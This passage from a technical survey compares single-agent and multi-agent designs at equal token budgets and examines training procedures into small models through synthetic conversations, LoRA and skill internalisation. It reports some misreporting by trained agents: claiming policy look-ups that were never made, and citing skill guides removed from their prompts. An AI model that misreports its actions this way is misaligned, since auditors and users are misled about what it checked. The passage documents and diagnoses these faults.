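ChatDev used about three times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer, so its higher score doesn't show that dividing the work was the best use of them. A single agent with the same budget could have reviewed and tested its own code. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a team with the best single agent at the same total cost, including messages. For a chain with L hand-overs, it estimates the cost as

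(L + 1)x + 2mL,

where x is the number of tokens each agent uses for its own work and m is the length of a message, which counts twice because one agent writes it and another reads it. Five roles that each use 2,000 tokens and pass on 1,000-token documents cost 10,000 + 8,000 = 18,000 tokens. A fair test would give the single agent all 18,000.

Researchers also disagree about which tokens to count. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly penalise a team for giving several instances the same prompt, so the study matches only the tokens that the models write, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents. This is reasonable for comparing how well the designs use the models' thinking, but a company also pays for the tokens its agents read.

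Comparisons between single agents and teams also have to match the tasks. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used an average of 121,000 tokens, almost twice as many as team runs. But the single agents had been given a mix of tasks that required more tokens, so this doesn't show that teams use fewer tokens for the same work.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares the two at equal budgets of thinking tokens, on questions that require linking several facts. Single agents did better, and the paper offers a mathematical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team passes on. If the team produces M from C alone, then

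I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. In the stolen-car claim, the customer's own words mention the keys, while the clerk's note may not.

The inequality guarantees an advantage only to an agent that makes perfect use of its context. Real models miss facts in long texts, and a good summary can make the important ones easier to find. The argument also doesn't apply when a team member adds information that wasn't in C, such as the result of a new database query. However, a single agent with the same tools could often run that query too.

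### Where separate roles still make sense

A team of model instances can read more than fits into one context window. If a large commercial claim comes with thousands of pages of reports, several instances can each read a part and send a summary to a coordinator. The coordinator's own window limits how many summaries it can read at once. A window of 200,000 tokens holds at most 40 summaries of 5,000 tokens each.

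Separate roles also let an organisation use different models for different jobs, perhaps a cheap one to sort documents and a stronger one to interpret the policy. *AgentBalance* (2025) chooses the models first and then decides how to connect them. At its tightest token budget, it scored 71.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 61.8% for a competing team design. Comparing two teams doesn't show that either would beat one strong model at the same price.

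Permissions are another reason to divide the work. An insurer may not want the instance that talks to customers to be able to make payments. It can give that power to a separate instance that sees only the policy, the approved amount and the evidence, so a persuasive customer cannot influence it directly. The protection comes from the restricted tools and information and would work just as well without a job title in the prompt.

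Sometimes the information belongs to different organisations, as when an insurer's agent negotiates with a repair shop's. Neither company would put all its files into a shared prompt, so a single agent isn't an option. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents with private information can fail in ways that MAST doesn't include, such as never discovering that another agent has a capability they need.

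## Training the procedure in from example runs

Prompts, orchestrators and role scaffolds give the agent its instructions while it works. An organisation can instead fine-tune a model on example runs of the procedure until it follows the steps without being given instructions. The model can then be small enough to run on the organisation's own hardware, and it doesn't have to reread the procedure on every call. Dennis and colleagues tested this on the travel, Zoom and insurance procedures they had used to compare prompting with orchestration.

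### From a flowchart to a trained model

Few organisations have thousands of clean recordings of one procedure, so Dennis and colleagues generate the example runs:

1. Someone draws the procedure as a flowchart, with an instruction for each node.
2. A program picks a route through the flowchart and a set of details for the case. For the claims routine, these could be a stolen car, a missing police report and an impatient customer who turns down the first offer.
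3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a conversation along that route, one turn at a time. For each turn, it receives the instruction for that node and everything written so far.
4. The small model trains on the finished conversations, without the node instructions. Training adjusts its weights until it predicts the text of the conversations well.
5. The organisation deploys the small model with a one-line system prompt and no orchestrator.

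The small model is therefore trained on many conversations in which the agent asks for a missing police report before discussing coverage, without being given a rule such as "do not discuss coverage until the file is complete". A habit that appears in nearly every conversation should be easy to learn this way, but an exact limit should be much harder. If payments above $10,000 need a second signature and few examples come near that amount, the model has little evidence of where the limit is.

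The number of examples per route varied widely. The travel model trained on 1,912 conversations for 86 routes, or about 22 each, and the Zoom model on 6,264 for 60 routes, or about 104 each. The insurance model had only 2,700 conversations for 2,381 routes. If the program picked routes evenly at random, about a third would have been missing from training. The model can still follow a new route if it has learned each branch separately, but Dennis and colleagues don't report separate results for seen and unseen routes.

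The examples also contained no tool calls. Claude wrote lines in which the agent confirms a customer's cover, but there was no policy database to check. A model that imitates such lines will probably learn to claim look-ups it hasn't made, as the fine-tuned agent did in the stolen-car transcript. An insurer would need to include real tool calls and their results in its examples.

Earlier papers had done this for other tasks. As Dennis and colleagues recount, FireAct (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on runs in which GPT-4 alternated reasoning with tool calls. The model's score on HotpotQA, a test of questions that need several facts, rose by 77%. SynTOD (2024) generated training conversations from a graph of states and transitions, much like the flowcharts here. WorkflowLLM (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 106,000 workflows that used 1,503 different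 software interfaces. None of the three papers compared running costs with those of a prompted or orchestrated agent, or measured how long a change to the procedure would take.

### How well the trained models did

Dennis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B (3 billion parameters) for travel booking and Qwen3-8B (8 billion) for the other two procedures. They ran 200 simulated conversations per procedure, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer and grading the transcripts, as before. They list i14, an AI company, as their affiliation. According to *i14*, a company profile by Creative Destruction Lab, the company helps businesses build their own specialised models and offers to host them, so a good result for small trained models would help it sell that service.

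Only the travel test isolates the effect of training. It compared the fine-tuned 3B model with the same model without fine-tuning, directed by an orchestrator. The trained version scored 0.17 to 0.22 points higher on four of the five criteria, and its small lead in accuracy could be due to chance. But the trained model failed in 11 of 200 conversations and the orchestrated one in 9, with failure defined, as in the earlier study, as a task success score of 3 or less.

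This comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of putting the whole procedure in the small model's prompt. The group's earlier results suggest that this orchestrator makes a strong model worse, so it may be a weak baseline for a small one too. Dennis and colleagues write that GPT-4.1, their second judge, also rated the trained 3B model higher, but their published GPT-4.1 scores don't include the orchestrated 3B model.

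The main comparison is with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it has the whole procedure in its prompt. In each cell, the trained model's average score comes first and prompted Claude's second:

| Criterion, scored from 1 to 5 | Travel (3B) | Zoom (8B) | Insurance (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 4.11 / 4.53 | 4.50 / 4.92 | 4.47 / 4.78 |
| Information accuracy | 4.75 / 4.64 | 4.26 / 4.92 | 4.40 / 4.78 |
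| Consistency | 4.34 / 4.96 | 4.42 / 5.00 | 4.51 / 4.82 |
| Handling surprises | 4.07 / 4.96 | 4.62 / 5.00 | 4.81 / 4.96 |
| Naturalness | 4.12 / 5.00 | 4.87 / 5.00 | 4.92 / 5.00 |

The 8B models reached 87% to 98% of prompted Claude's averages. These figures are slightly inflated because the lowest possible score is 1, which is 20% of the maximum. Measured from 1, the range is 83% to 98%. The 3B model reached only about 82% on handling surprises and naturalness. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the larger model closed this gap, but they also changed the procedure and the training data, and they didn't train an 8B model on travel.

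As a judge, GPT-4.1 gave prompted Claude a similar lead overall, but some of its scores differed from Claude's. Claude had rated the 3B travel model above prompted Claude for information accuracy, while GPT-4.1 rated it well below, at 4.12 against 4.96. On insurance, Claude gave the trained model and the orchestrated version of Claude about the same score for task success, while GPT-4.1 gave the trained model 4.16 and the orchestrated one 4.64. Whether a small trained model matches an orchestrated frontier model therefore depends partly on the judge.

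### Failure rates

Averages hide how often a conversation goes wrong. Dennis and colleagues had reported prompted Claude's failure rates in their earlier paper, and they look quite different beside those of the trained models:

| Share of conversations that failed | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained small model | 5.5% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude with the whole procedure in its prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

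On Zoom support, the trained model failed in 22 conversations, while prompted Claude failed in one. That gap is larger than the trained model's average task success, 91% of Claude's, would suggest. The insurance gap, 18 failures against 10, could be due to chance.

In the travel result, by contrast, the trained model failed less often than prompted Claude, even though prompted Claude had the higher average score. The trained model's average was lower because fewer of its conversations earned top scores. If the judge gave only whole numbers, the trained model's average of 4.11 and failure rate of 5.5% imply that between 17% and 28% of its conversations scored 5, compared with between 65% and 88% for prompted Claude. An organisation that mainly wants to avoid failures could reasonably choose the trained model, while one that wants excellent service could reasonably choose prompted Claude.

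The Zoom support model probably did worst because its task requires the most outside knowledge. The agent has to know where a setting is and what an error code means. The model's lowest score was for information accuracy, and Dennis and colleagues also blame a lack of broad knowledge rather than a failure to follow the steps. More examples of the same routes may not help much, since this model already had the most training data of the three. An organisation with a similar problem could let the small model look up facts in a manual, although the team didn't test this.

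Dennis and colleagues also argue that a trained model can't make routing errors, because it has no separate router call that could pick the wrong branch. But the model can still take the wrong branch itself by skipping a question or moving to settlement too early. Without an orchestrator, there is no record of which step the model was on, so an engineer has to work it out from the transcript.

### A festival in the wrong month

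One of the printed transcripts contains a mistake that the grader missed. Two friends with flexible dates want to spend six days in Japan, see a festival and do some water sports. The trained agent recommends going for the Gion Festival "in late May/early June" and later confirms a trip to Kyoto and the coast. The festival takes place in July, so the friends would arrive weeks too early, but the conversation scored 5 out of 5 for task success and for naturalness.

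The scoring rules make this kind of error easy to miss. Task success measures whether the agent took the customer through the procedure to an end point, and information accuracy mainly measures whether it kept to what the customer had said. Neither requires the judge to check facts about the world. The transcript doesn't show where the wrong date came from. The 3B model may have made it up, or Claude may have written it in a training conversation. An organisation that generates its examples should have someone check the facts in them, because the trained model can learn to repeat mistakes in them.

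The tests also stayed within the flowchart, because the team designed the scenarios to cover its routes. The simulated customers could be vague, sceptical or slow to accept an offer, but no result shows what a trained model does when a case needs a step that the flowchart doesn't include.

### What a trained model costs

Dennis and colleagues estimate that building a trained model costs $50 to $80, with about $40 going to generating the conversations and $10 to $40 to computing time. They estimate that running it costs a tenth of a cent or less per conversation, 128 to 462 times less than prompted Claude. Some of the saving comes from shorter prompts, since the procedure is no longer sent with every call, but most comes from the lower price per token. They assume a rented A100, a data-centre graphics processor, at $2.50 an hour. That works out at about $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.23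 per million written, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The authors say that a trained model pays for itself within 500 conversations on every procedure. Their own figures give a wider range, and the price of the prompted baseline differs between their two papers:

| | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Claude per conversation, earlier paper | $0.103 | $0.076 | $0.223 |
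| Prompted Claude per conversation, later paper | $0.133 | $0.103 | $0.103 |
| Conversations to recover $50 to $80, earlier prices | 490 to 780 | 660 to 1,060 | 220 to 360 |
| Conversations to recover $50 to $80, later prices | 380 to 610 | 490 to 780 | 490 to 780 |

For insurance, the earlier price is more credible. Dennis and colleagues counted 68,132 tokens per conversation, which would cost at least $0.204 even if all of them were input tokens. The later price is the same as the one for Zoom, so it may be a copying error. The discrepancy matters little to a company with thousands of customers, because on any of these figures, about a thousand conversations would save enough to cover the cost of training.

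The price of an idle GPU matters far more. The estimate of a tenth of a cent per conversation assumes that the GPU is always busy with a full batch. A reserved GPU at $2.50 an hour costs $60 a day whether anybody uses it or not, so it would have to handle 60,000 conversations a day to match that estimate. An insurer with 100 claims conversations a day would pay $60 for the GPU, or about $22 for prompted Claude. The trained model becomes cheaper at around 270 conversations a day, or 580 with the later price.

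An insurer can lower that threshold by renting the GPU only in office hours or sharing it with other work. It could also lower the cost of the prompted agent, because several providers, including Anthropic, charge much less for the start of a prompt if it is unchanged from one they recently processed. This repeated text made up more than half of the tokens in the insurance test, but the comparison uses the full price for all tokens.

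The cost of extra failures can also cancel out the saving. On insurance, the trained model saves about $22 per hundred conversations but has four more failures, so it pays off only if each extra failure costs less than about $5.60. On Zoom support, it saves $8 to $10 per hundred conversations but has between ten and eleven more failures, so each would have to cost less than a dollar. A follow-up call from a support employee costs more than that. On travel, the trained model is cheaper and fails less often.

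Besides costing less, running a model locally reduced waiting times on two of the procedures. An insurance conversation took 43 seconds with the trained model, compared with 53 for prompted Claude and 121 for the orchestrated version. But on travel the trained model was the slowest, at 69 seconds against 56 for prompted Claude, because it had learned to ask one question at a time and needed about six more turns. Running locally also keeps customers' messages on the organisation's own servers, but the procedure itself doesn't stay private, because Claude receives every node's instruction while it writes the training conversations.

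### Retraining after a change

When a rule changes, an organisation has to generate new conversations and train the model again. Dennis and colleagues put the full cycle at 30 to 50 minutes:

| Stage | Time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about 1,600 conversations | 15 to 30 minutes | Many calls to Claude in parallel |
| Fine-tuning an 8B model | 10 to 15 minutes | Eight H200 GPUs, a faster type than the A100 |
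| Testing 50 scenarios | About 5 minutes | A server that already has the model loaded |

The cycle takes three to four hours on a single A100, and most of that time is training. This is fast enough for a company that changes its claims rules a few times a year.

The team generated more than the 1,600 conversations for every model it tested. It generated 2,125 for the travel model, including some set aside for testing, 3,000 for insurance and almost 7,000 for Zoom. Nobody has shown that 1,600 would produce the same quality. At the same rate, the Zoom data alone would take one to two hours to write.

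Fifty test scenarios are also too few to approve a new version. A fault that affects one conversation in fifty has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of them. If the true failure rate is 9%, the rate in a sample of 50 could easily be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The insurer would do better to run several hundred scenarios and have a handler read the ones that involve the changed rule. The extra runs add some minutes of computing time.

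### Training a small correction instead of the whole model

Dennis and colleagues changed every weight in their models. For the 8B model, this takes about 96 gigabytes of memory to hold the weights and the extra values used in training, compared with about 16 for the weights alone. Most organisations that fine-tune use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

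A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company, writes the corrected matrix as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where W is the original matrix, B and A are the two small matrices that LoRA trains, r is the rank and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 4.2 million of its numbers. With LoRA at rank 16, B has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 2,048 columns, and together they contain only 65,536 numbers.

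The rank limits how varied the correction can be. At rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row, while at rank 16 every row is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. Low-rank training works well if a task needs only a few such patterns.

Tone seems to be a task of that kind. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) used LoRA to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model speak in a conversational style. With just 100 training examples, most versions gave a suitably simple answer more than 90% of the time, which prompting the same model had not achieved. Marquardt and Brule work for Restack, a software company, and they measured style with the same readability formula they had used to select the training examples. The result still suggests that an insurer could train the tone of its letters into a model with a small correction.

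### Whether LoRA can learn a procedure

The i14 group argues that procedures are different. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, trained the same Qwen models on the same conversations with LoRA. On travel booking, they tried ranks 16, 32, 64 and 128. Average task success was 2.50, 2.54, 2.44 and 2.10, compared with 4.11 for full fine-tuning. At least 95% of the conversations still reached an end point, but the agents got there by skipping decisions or leaving out required questions. On the other two procedures, the team tried ranks 32 and 128:

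| Task success | Judge | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel (3B) | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 |
| Zoom (8B) | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 |
| Insurance (8B) | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

Full fine-tuning beat LoRA in every comparison with both judges, but the gaps were much smaller in GPT-4.1's scores than in Claude's. At rank 32, averaged over all five criteria, the gap on insurance was 0.85 points with GPT-4.1 and 2.17 with Claude. On Zoom, it was 0.22 with GPT-4.1 and 0.90 with Claude. According to the paper, Claude marked down contradictions and made-up details more severely, while GPT-4.1 mostly checked whether the conversation had gone through the stages. If that's right, Claude's scores are the better guide for an insurer. Going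 by GPT-4.1's scores, LoRA looks almost good enough for Zoom support.

To explain the failure, the team subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and used singular value decomposition to split the difference into separate patterns, ordered by size. The 128 largest patterns contained only 43% to 51% of the total change, measured as the sum of the squared weight changes. Mathematically, no rank-128 correction can come closer to the full change. Dennis and colleagues conclude that LoRA has too little room for a procedure.

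The theorem limits how closely LoRA can copy one particular set of weight changes, but not how well it can do the job, because many different changes can produce the same behaviour. Full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the rank of its changes, so a good part of them may have little effect on what the agent says. The team could test this by adding only the 128 largest patterns in the changes to the original model and running the 200 conversations again, but the paper reports no such test. If that model followed the procedure, low rank would not be the obstacle. It would also help to measure the changes for a task like tone of voice, where LoRA works, which the paper doesn't report either. If those changes are just as spread out, the measurement doesn't explain why procedures are harder.

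Thinking Machines reached a much more favourable view of LoRA. The company trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) for every setting. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it was applied to all the layers of the model. It fell behind when the data held more information than the correction could store. In some tests it also fell behind when each training step used a large batch of examples, whatever the rank. In mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a smaller replication with Qwen3-4B and 6,400 examples, LoRA could also match full fine-tuning when data was limited.

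By this account, LoRA had plenty of room for the travel procedure. Thinking Machines estimates roughly one bit of information per token of training data and two bits of storage per trained number. The 1,912 training conversations probably total about 3 million tokens. The smallest correction in the travel test had 13 million numbers, enough to store 26 million bits, or about eight times what was needed for the data. The Zoom results also suggest that LoRA wasn't short of room, since it came closest to full fine-tuning on the procedure with the most training data.

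The two groups' measurements may not conflict. For training on examples, Thinking Machines measured only the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Dennis and colleagues found that LoRA at rank 32 had a lower loss on unseen travel conversations than full fine-tuning (0.81 versus 0.89), but the agent behaved much worse. A model can predict most of the words in a conversation from the few sentences before them. Whether the agent asks for the police report or moves on to the settlement affects only a small share of the words, so a model can get many of these decisions wrong and still have a low loss. Thinking Machines' result therefore doesn't show that LoRA can learn a procedure.

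The i14 experiment also has weaknesses. The team used a single learning rate for LoRA, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. That ratio matches Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, but the team also raised α in proportion to the rank, keeping α/r at 2 in every run. Thinking Machines kept α at 32, which makes α/r 2 at rank 16 but only 0.25 at rank 128, and notes that a larger α requires a lower learning rate. The steps in the rank-128 runs may therefore have been much too large, which could explain why the highest rank did worst on travel. This can't explain the poor result at rank 16, where the two groups' settings match.

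Too much training is another possible cause. LoRA's loss on unseen conversations began to rise after the third pass through the data, a sign that the model was memorising its examples, but training continued for 20 passes. The paper used the version with the lowest loss for full fine-tuning, but doesn't say which LoRA version it scored. If it was the last one, the comparison was unfair to LoRA. All the models came from the Qwen family, and all three procedures were customer service conversations.

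Both companies have a commercial stake in the answer. i14 builds custom models for businesses, and Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, notes that Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a paid service for LoRA training, in the same week as its study. Nobody without such a stake has yet trained both kinds of model on a procedure, tried several learning rates and graded the conversations.

An organisation with one routine gains little from LoRA, because full fine-tuning of a small model costs at most about $40 in computing time. The case for LoRA is stronger with forty routines, because forty separate 8B models would take up 640 gigabytes, far more than one GPU can hold. Forty rank-128 LoRA adapters would need about 28 gigabytes, plus 16 for the model they share, and one server can switch between them from one customer to the next. Sharing a server would also keep an expensive GPU busier. An insurer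 considering this could train one routine with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, trying three or four learning rates for LoRA, and choose by reading how the agents handle claims instead of comparing the models' loss values.

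## Training the procedure in with rewards and removing the prompt

The small models in the i14 group's tests learned a procedure from conversations that another model had written. Internalisation instead starts with a model that follows the procedure from its prompt, and trains it until it no longer needs the text. This could suit an insurer that has a working claims skill but doesn't want to include it in every call to the model. Training can teach the model to copy the prompted model's behaviour, reward successful attempts, or do both.

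### Copying a model that has the instructions

In context distillation, a teacher model receives the instructions and a student model doesn't, and training makes the student's replies match the teacher's. Teacher and student can start as copies of the same model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = E[ KL( g(y | x) ‖ f(y | x, c) ) ].

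Here x is the input (such as a customer's message), c is the instructions, and y is a reply. The student, with weights θ, gives each reply the probability g(y | x), while the teacher gives it f(y | x, c). E is the average over the training inputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ g × log(g / f), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Suppose a customer reports a stolen car and there are only two possible replies. The teacher, which has the claims routine, assigns a probability of 95% to asking for the police report and 5% to making an offer. The student assigns 50% to each. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83. Training lowers it by moving the student towards the teacher's 95%. With real text, the software makes this comparison for every token.

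In this version, which *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) calls on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher assesses them. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the runs and the student learns to match them, most simply by fine-tuning on those runs with the instructions deleted. On-policy training has the advantage of covering the student's own mistakes. If the student makes an offer too early, the teacher's probabilities for the next message contain information about how to recover. The recordings used to train the self-steering van ALVINN had too few examples of recovering from mistakes.

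Copying also passes on the teacher's errors. A student that perfectly matches a teacher will misread the same exclusion clauses. Training with rewards doesn't have this limit, because rewards depend on how well an attempt went, regardless of what the teacher would have done.

### Why rewards alone can fail

Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each task. A scoring rule gives attempt i a reward rᵢ, and the software calculates its advantage:

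Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

This happens often when a model starts out weak. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained models in groups of eight attempts on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. Before training, its 3-billion-parameter model completed only 3.1% of the tasks that involve two objects. If the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard, only about 22% of groups would contain a success. With written skills in the prompt, the model completed 9.4%, which would raise that share to about 55%.

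Leaving the skills in the prompt causes the opposite problem, because the model can earn its rewards by reading them, without having to remember them. Lu and colleagues tested two training methods that allowed all six skill files to stay in the prompt to the end. When they then removed the skills, success fell by 12.3 points with one method and 13.3 with the other.

### How SKILL0 withdraws the skills

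SKILL0 starts with all the skills in the prompt and ends with none. Each file covers one type of task, and training goes as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers sort a set of validation tasks by skill file, so that each file has its own tasks for testing it.
2. The model trains with GRPO while all the files are in its prompt.
3. Every ten training steps, the software runs the validation tasks with and without skills. A file's helpfulness is the model's accuracy with skills minus its accuracy without them.
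4. The software drops files that don't help, ranks the rest by helpfulness, and keeps only as many as the current budget allows.
5. The budget shrinks at each stage until it reaches zero, and the model trains through the last stage with no skills at all.

For N files and S stages, the budget at stage s is N × (S − s) / (S − 1), rounded up. With six files and three stages, the budgets are 6, 3 and 0.

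An insurer could split its claims routine into six files in the same way. Suppose that in the second stage the file on documents still raises accuracy by 12 points, coverage by 8, settlement by 5 and fraud by 1, while the files on claim types and escalation no longer help. The software drops those last two, and also drops fraud because the budget allows only three files.

Choosing the right files seems to matter a lot. When Lu and colleagues kept random files instead of the most helpful ones, the final success rate without skills fell from 87.9% to 62.9%. They also found that the files' helpfulness started low, rose and then fell back towards zero. The model had to learn to use the skills before it could learn to do without them, so a low helpfulness score early in training doesn't mean a file is useless.

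### What SKILL0 achieved

Lu and colleagues compared SKILL0 with plain GRPO and with SkillRL, which also uses reinforcement learning but keeps skills in the prompt at run time. SKILL0 saves tokens by turning the history of each run into an image, so they compared it with AgentOCR too, which does the same without skills. Search questions require the model to look up facts with a search tool.

| Average success | ALFWorld, 3B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | Search questions, 3B model | Search questions, 7B model |
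|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.9% | 81.8% | 36.4% | 41.9% |
| AgentOCR | 78.2% | 81.2% | 34.2% | 40.1% |
| SkillRL, skills kept | 82.4% | 89.9% | 38.9% | 47.1% |
| SKILL0, no skills at run time | 87.9% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 44.4% |

On ALFWorld, SKILL0's models did at least as well without skills as SkillRL's did with them. The 3B comparison favors SKILL0, because Lu and colleagues ran a simplified SkillRL that left out its initial training phase and never updated its skills. With the 7B model, SkillRL matched SKILL0 on ALFWorld and scored 2.7 points higher on search questions.

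The results on the search test also depend heavily on Bamboogle, one of its seven sets of questions. With the 3B model, SKILL0 scored 63.7% on Bamboogle and GRPO scored 26.4%. On the other six sets, GRPO averaged about one point higher than SKILL0 with the 3B model and about two points higher with the 7B model. The search test is therefore weak evidence that withdrawing skills works better than never using them.

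The ALFWorld test tasks belong to the same six categories as the training tasks, such as cleaning or cooling an object and putting it somewhere. The results therefore show that a model can learn six routines and apply them in new rooms, but not that it could handle a seventh kind of task. Five of the seven search sets, however, came from outside the training data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that using the method in a new field requires sorting the validation tasks again, and that the method depends on good initial skills.

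SKILL0 with the 3B model used about 380 tokens per step on ALFWorld, compared with 2,210 for SkillRL, but much of this saving comes from the images, since AgentOCR also used 380. The comparison is cleaner on WebShop, a simulated online store, where the same 3B model used 940 tokens per step with skills and 490 without.

An independent test was less favourable. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, ran several methods on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model:

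| Method | Tasks completed | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no skill | 39.4% | none |
| No training, skill in the prompt | 67.5% | none |
| SKILL0 | 81.0% | 19.1 hours |
| Plain GRPO | 92.0% | 5.7 hours |

With 274 test tasks, the gap between GRPO and SKILL0 is too large to be due to chance. The order may have reversed because Qwen3.5-4B already completed 39.4% of tasks without help, so nearly every group of eight attempts at an average task would contain a success. Skills matter less if the model can find the solution by itself. The researchers were also testing a competing method, and may have tuned SKILL0 less well than its developers did. An insurer should probably try plain GRPO first and add a skill curriculum only if its agent rarely succeeds.

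### Citing a skill that isn't there

Liu and colleagues mainly studied a fault in the simplest kind of context distillation. A teacher with a skill in its prompt may write "According to the provided guide, I should open the container". If the developer deletes the skill from the prompt and trains the student on that sentence, the student learns to cite a guide it doesn't have. Such references appeared in 18.3% to 75.4% of the successful teacher runs. After full fine-tuning on those runs, they appeared in 12.2% to 46.0% of the student's test runs. With LoRA, the share reached 79.8% in one case.

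The fault doesn't seem to lower success. Models fine-tuned with the skill deleted had task completion rates 3.8 to 8.0 points higher than models fine-tuned with it in place, when neither had it at test time. But the references mislead anyone who reviews the agent's reasoning. If a claims agent writes "under section 3 of the claims guide", an auditor may assume that the agent read the current guide, when it was repeating a phrase from training.

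Asking the teacher not to mention the skill raised the share of runs that referred to it from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, partly because the teacher wrote about the instruction itself. Searching for words such as "guide" doesn't work well either, since a sentence may refer to a guide that the agent really has.

The solution Liu and colleagues propose is to find these sentences with a small classifier. For each sentence, it compares how likely the model finds the words with the skill in its prompt and without it. A reference to the skill becomes much less likely when the skill is gone. So does a good plan that the skill suggested, so the classifier also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence to tell the two apart. The training software then either ignores the flagged sentences or has another model rewrite them. Ignoring them produced these results with full fine-tuning:

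| Test | Model | Runs citing a missing skill, before and after the fix | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 4B | 16.1% to 4.4% | 83.9% to 85.0% |
| | 9B | 33.9% to 1.8% | 82.8% to 85.8% |
| WebShop | 4B | 46.0% to 3.4% | 39.2% to 41.6% |
| | 9B | 12.2% to 1.0% | 46.8% to 47.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 4B | 15.8% to 1.3% | 13.3% to 16.8% |
| | 9B | 37.3% to 10.3% | 27.5% to 29.5% |

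The small gains in tasks completed could be due to chance, but the fix clearly did no harm. It affected at most 1.2% of the training text for the 4B models. Ignoring a similar amount of randomly chosen reasoning on WebShop left the share of runs with such references at 49.4%, so the fix depends on finding the right sentences.

The fine-tuning took about 1.25 hours on ALFWorld, excluding data preparation. Reinforcement learning also worked better after it. With 60 rounds of GRPO added, the 4B model completed 96.4% of tasks, compared with 92.0% for GRPO alone. The difference is 12 tasks out of 274, from one run of each, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

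### Learning from the agent's own skills or from users' runs

SKILL0 needs someone to supply its skills, but in *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) the agent writes its own during training. It summarises its successful runs as short rules for when and how to do something. The software then compares attempts with and without each rule, and trains the unprompted model on attempts where the rules helped. On ALFWorld, SIRI had a success rate of 93.0%, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same situation. On WebShop, SIRI reached 81.3%, compared with 72.8% for GiGPO.

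SIRI copies the actions without the reasoning, which should avoid most references to missing skills. But an agent can discover only rules that affect its rewards. It might learn that asking for all the documents at once saves time, but not that the insurer requires a second signature on large payments, unless the reward includes that requirement.

*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs from real users, for which the original software environment is often no longer available. The agent successfully loaded a skill and then used it in only 3.2% of the 3.35 million runs. The researchers selected good runs, deleted the steps that loaded general skills, such as code review, and fine-tuned models on what remained of those runs. They kept the steps that loaded skills for private systems and other specific resources, so that the models would still learn to load those skills.

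This mix of training data proved important:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, SkillCore's mix | 42.8% | 7.3% |
| Quality gain, only runs with the skill steps deleted | 54.4% | 16.0% |
| Specific skills loaded when needed, before training | 50.0% | 65.4% |
| The same, after training on SkillCore's mix | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| The same, after training only on runs with the skill steps deleted | 13.2% | 7.0% |

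The abstract reports a 54.4% gain for SkillCore on the small model, but in the results table that figure belongs to the version that largely stopped loading specific skills. The quality scores are also less reliable than the loading rates, because Claude Opus 4.8 both helped edit the training runs and graded the results, and the tests replayed recorded tool results instead of running the tools. Still, the drop in skill loading is large enough to worry an insurer that trains general habits into the model and keeps its payment limits in a skill file. Its training data should include cases in which the agent opens that file.

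### Long policy documents

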